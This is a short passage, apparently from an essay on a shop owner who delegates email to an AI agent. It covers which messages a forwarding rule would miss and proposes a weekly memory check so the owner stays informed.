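With this arrangement, the supplier's message would have reached the owner on Monday whether or not the agent rated it as important. The customer's question would have reached them on Thursday, because it was about a date. But the rule would miss other kinds of messages. If a new customer wrote that they were allergic to a certain wood oil, and asked for nothing, the agent would thank them and the owner would probably never know.

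To check whether the arrangement is working, the owner could write down from memory, once a week before opening the list, when the next three deliveries are due and which orders depend on them. This takes two minutes and measures the owner's knowledge directly, unlike the digest or the random sample. An owner who often got the answers wrong could answer more of the mail themselves, much as researchers in the 1996 experiment returned the engine gauges to people who were catching too few failures.
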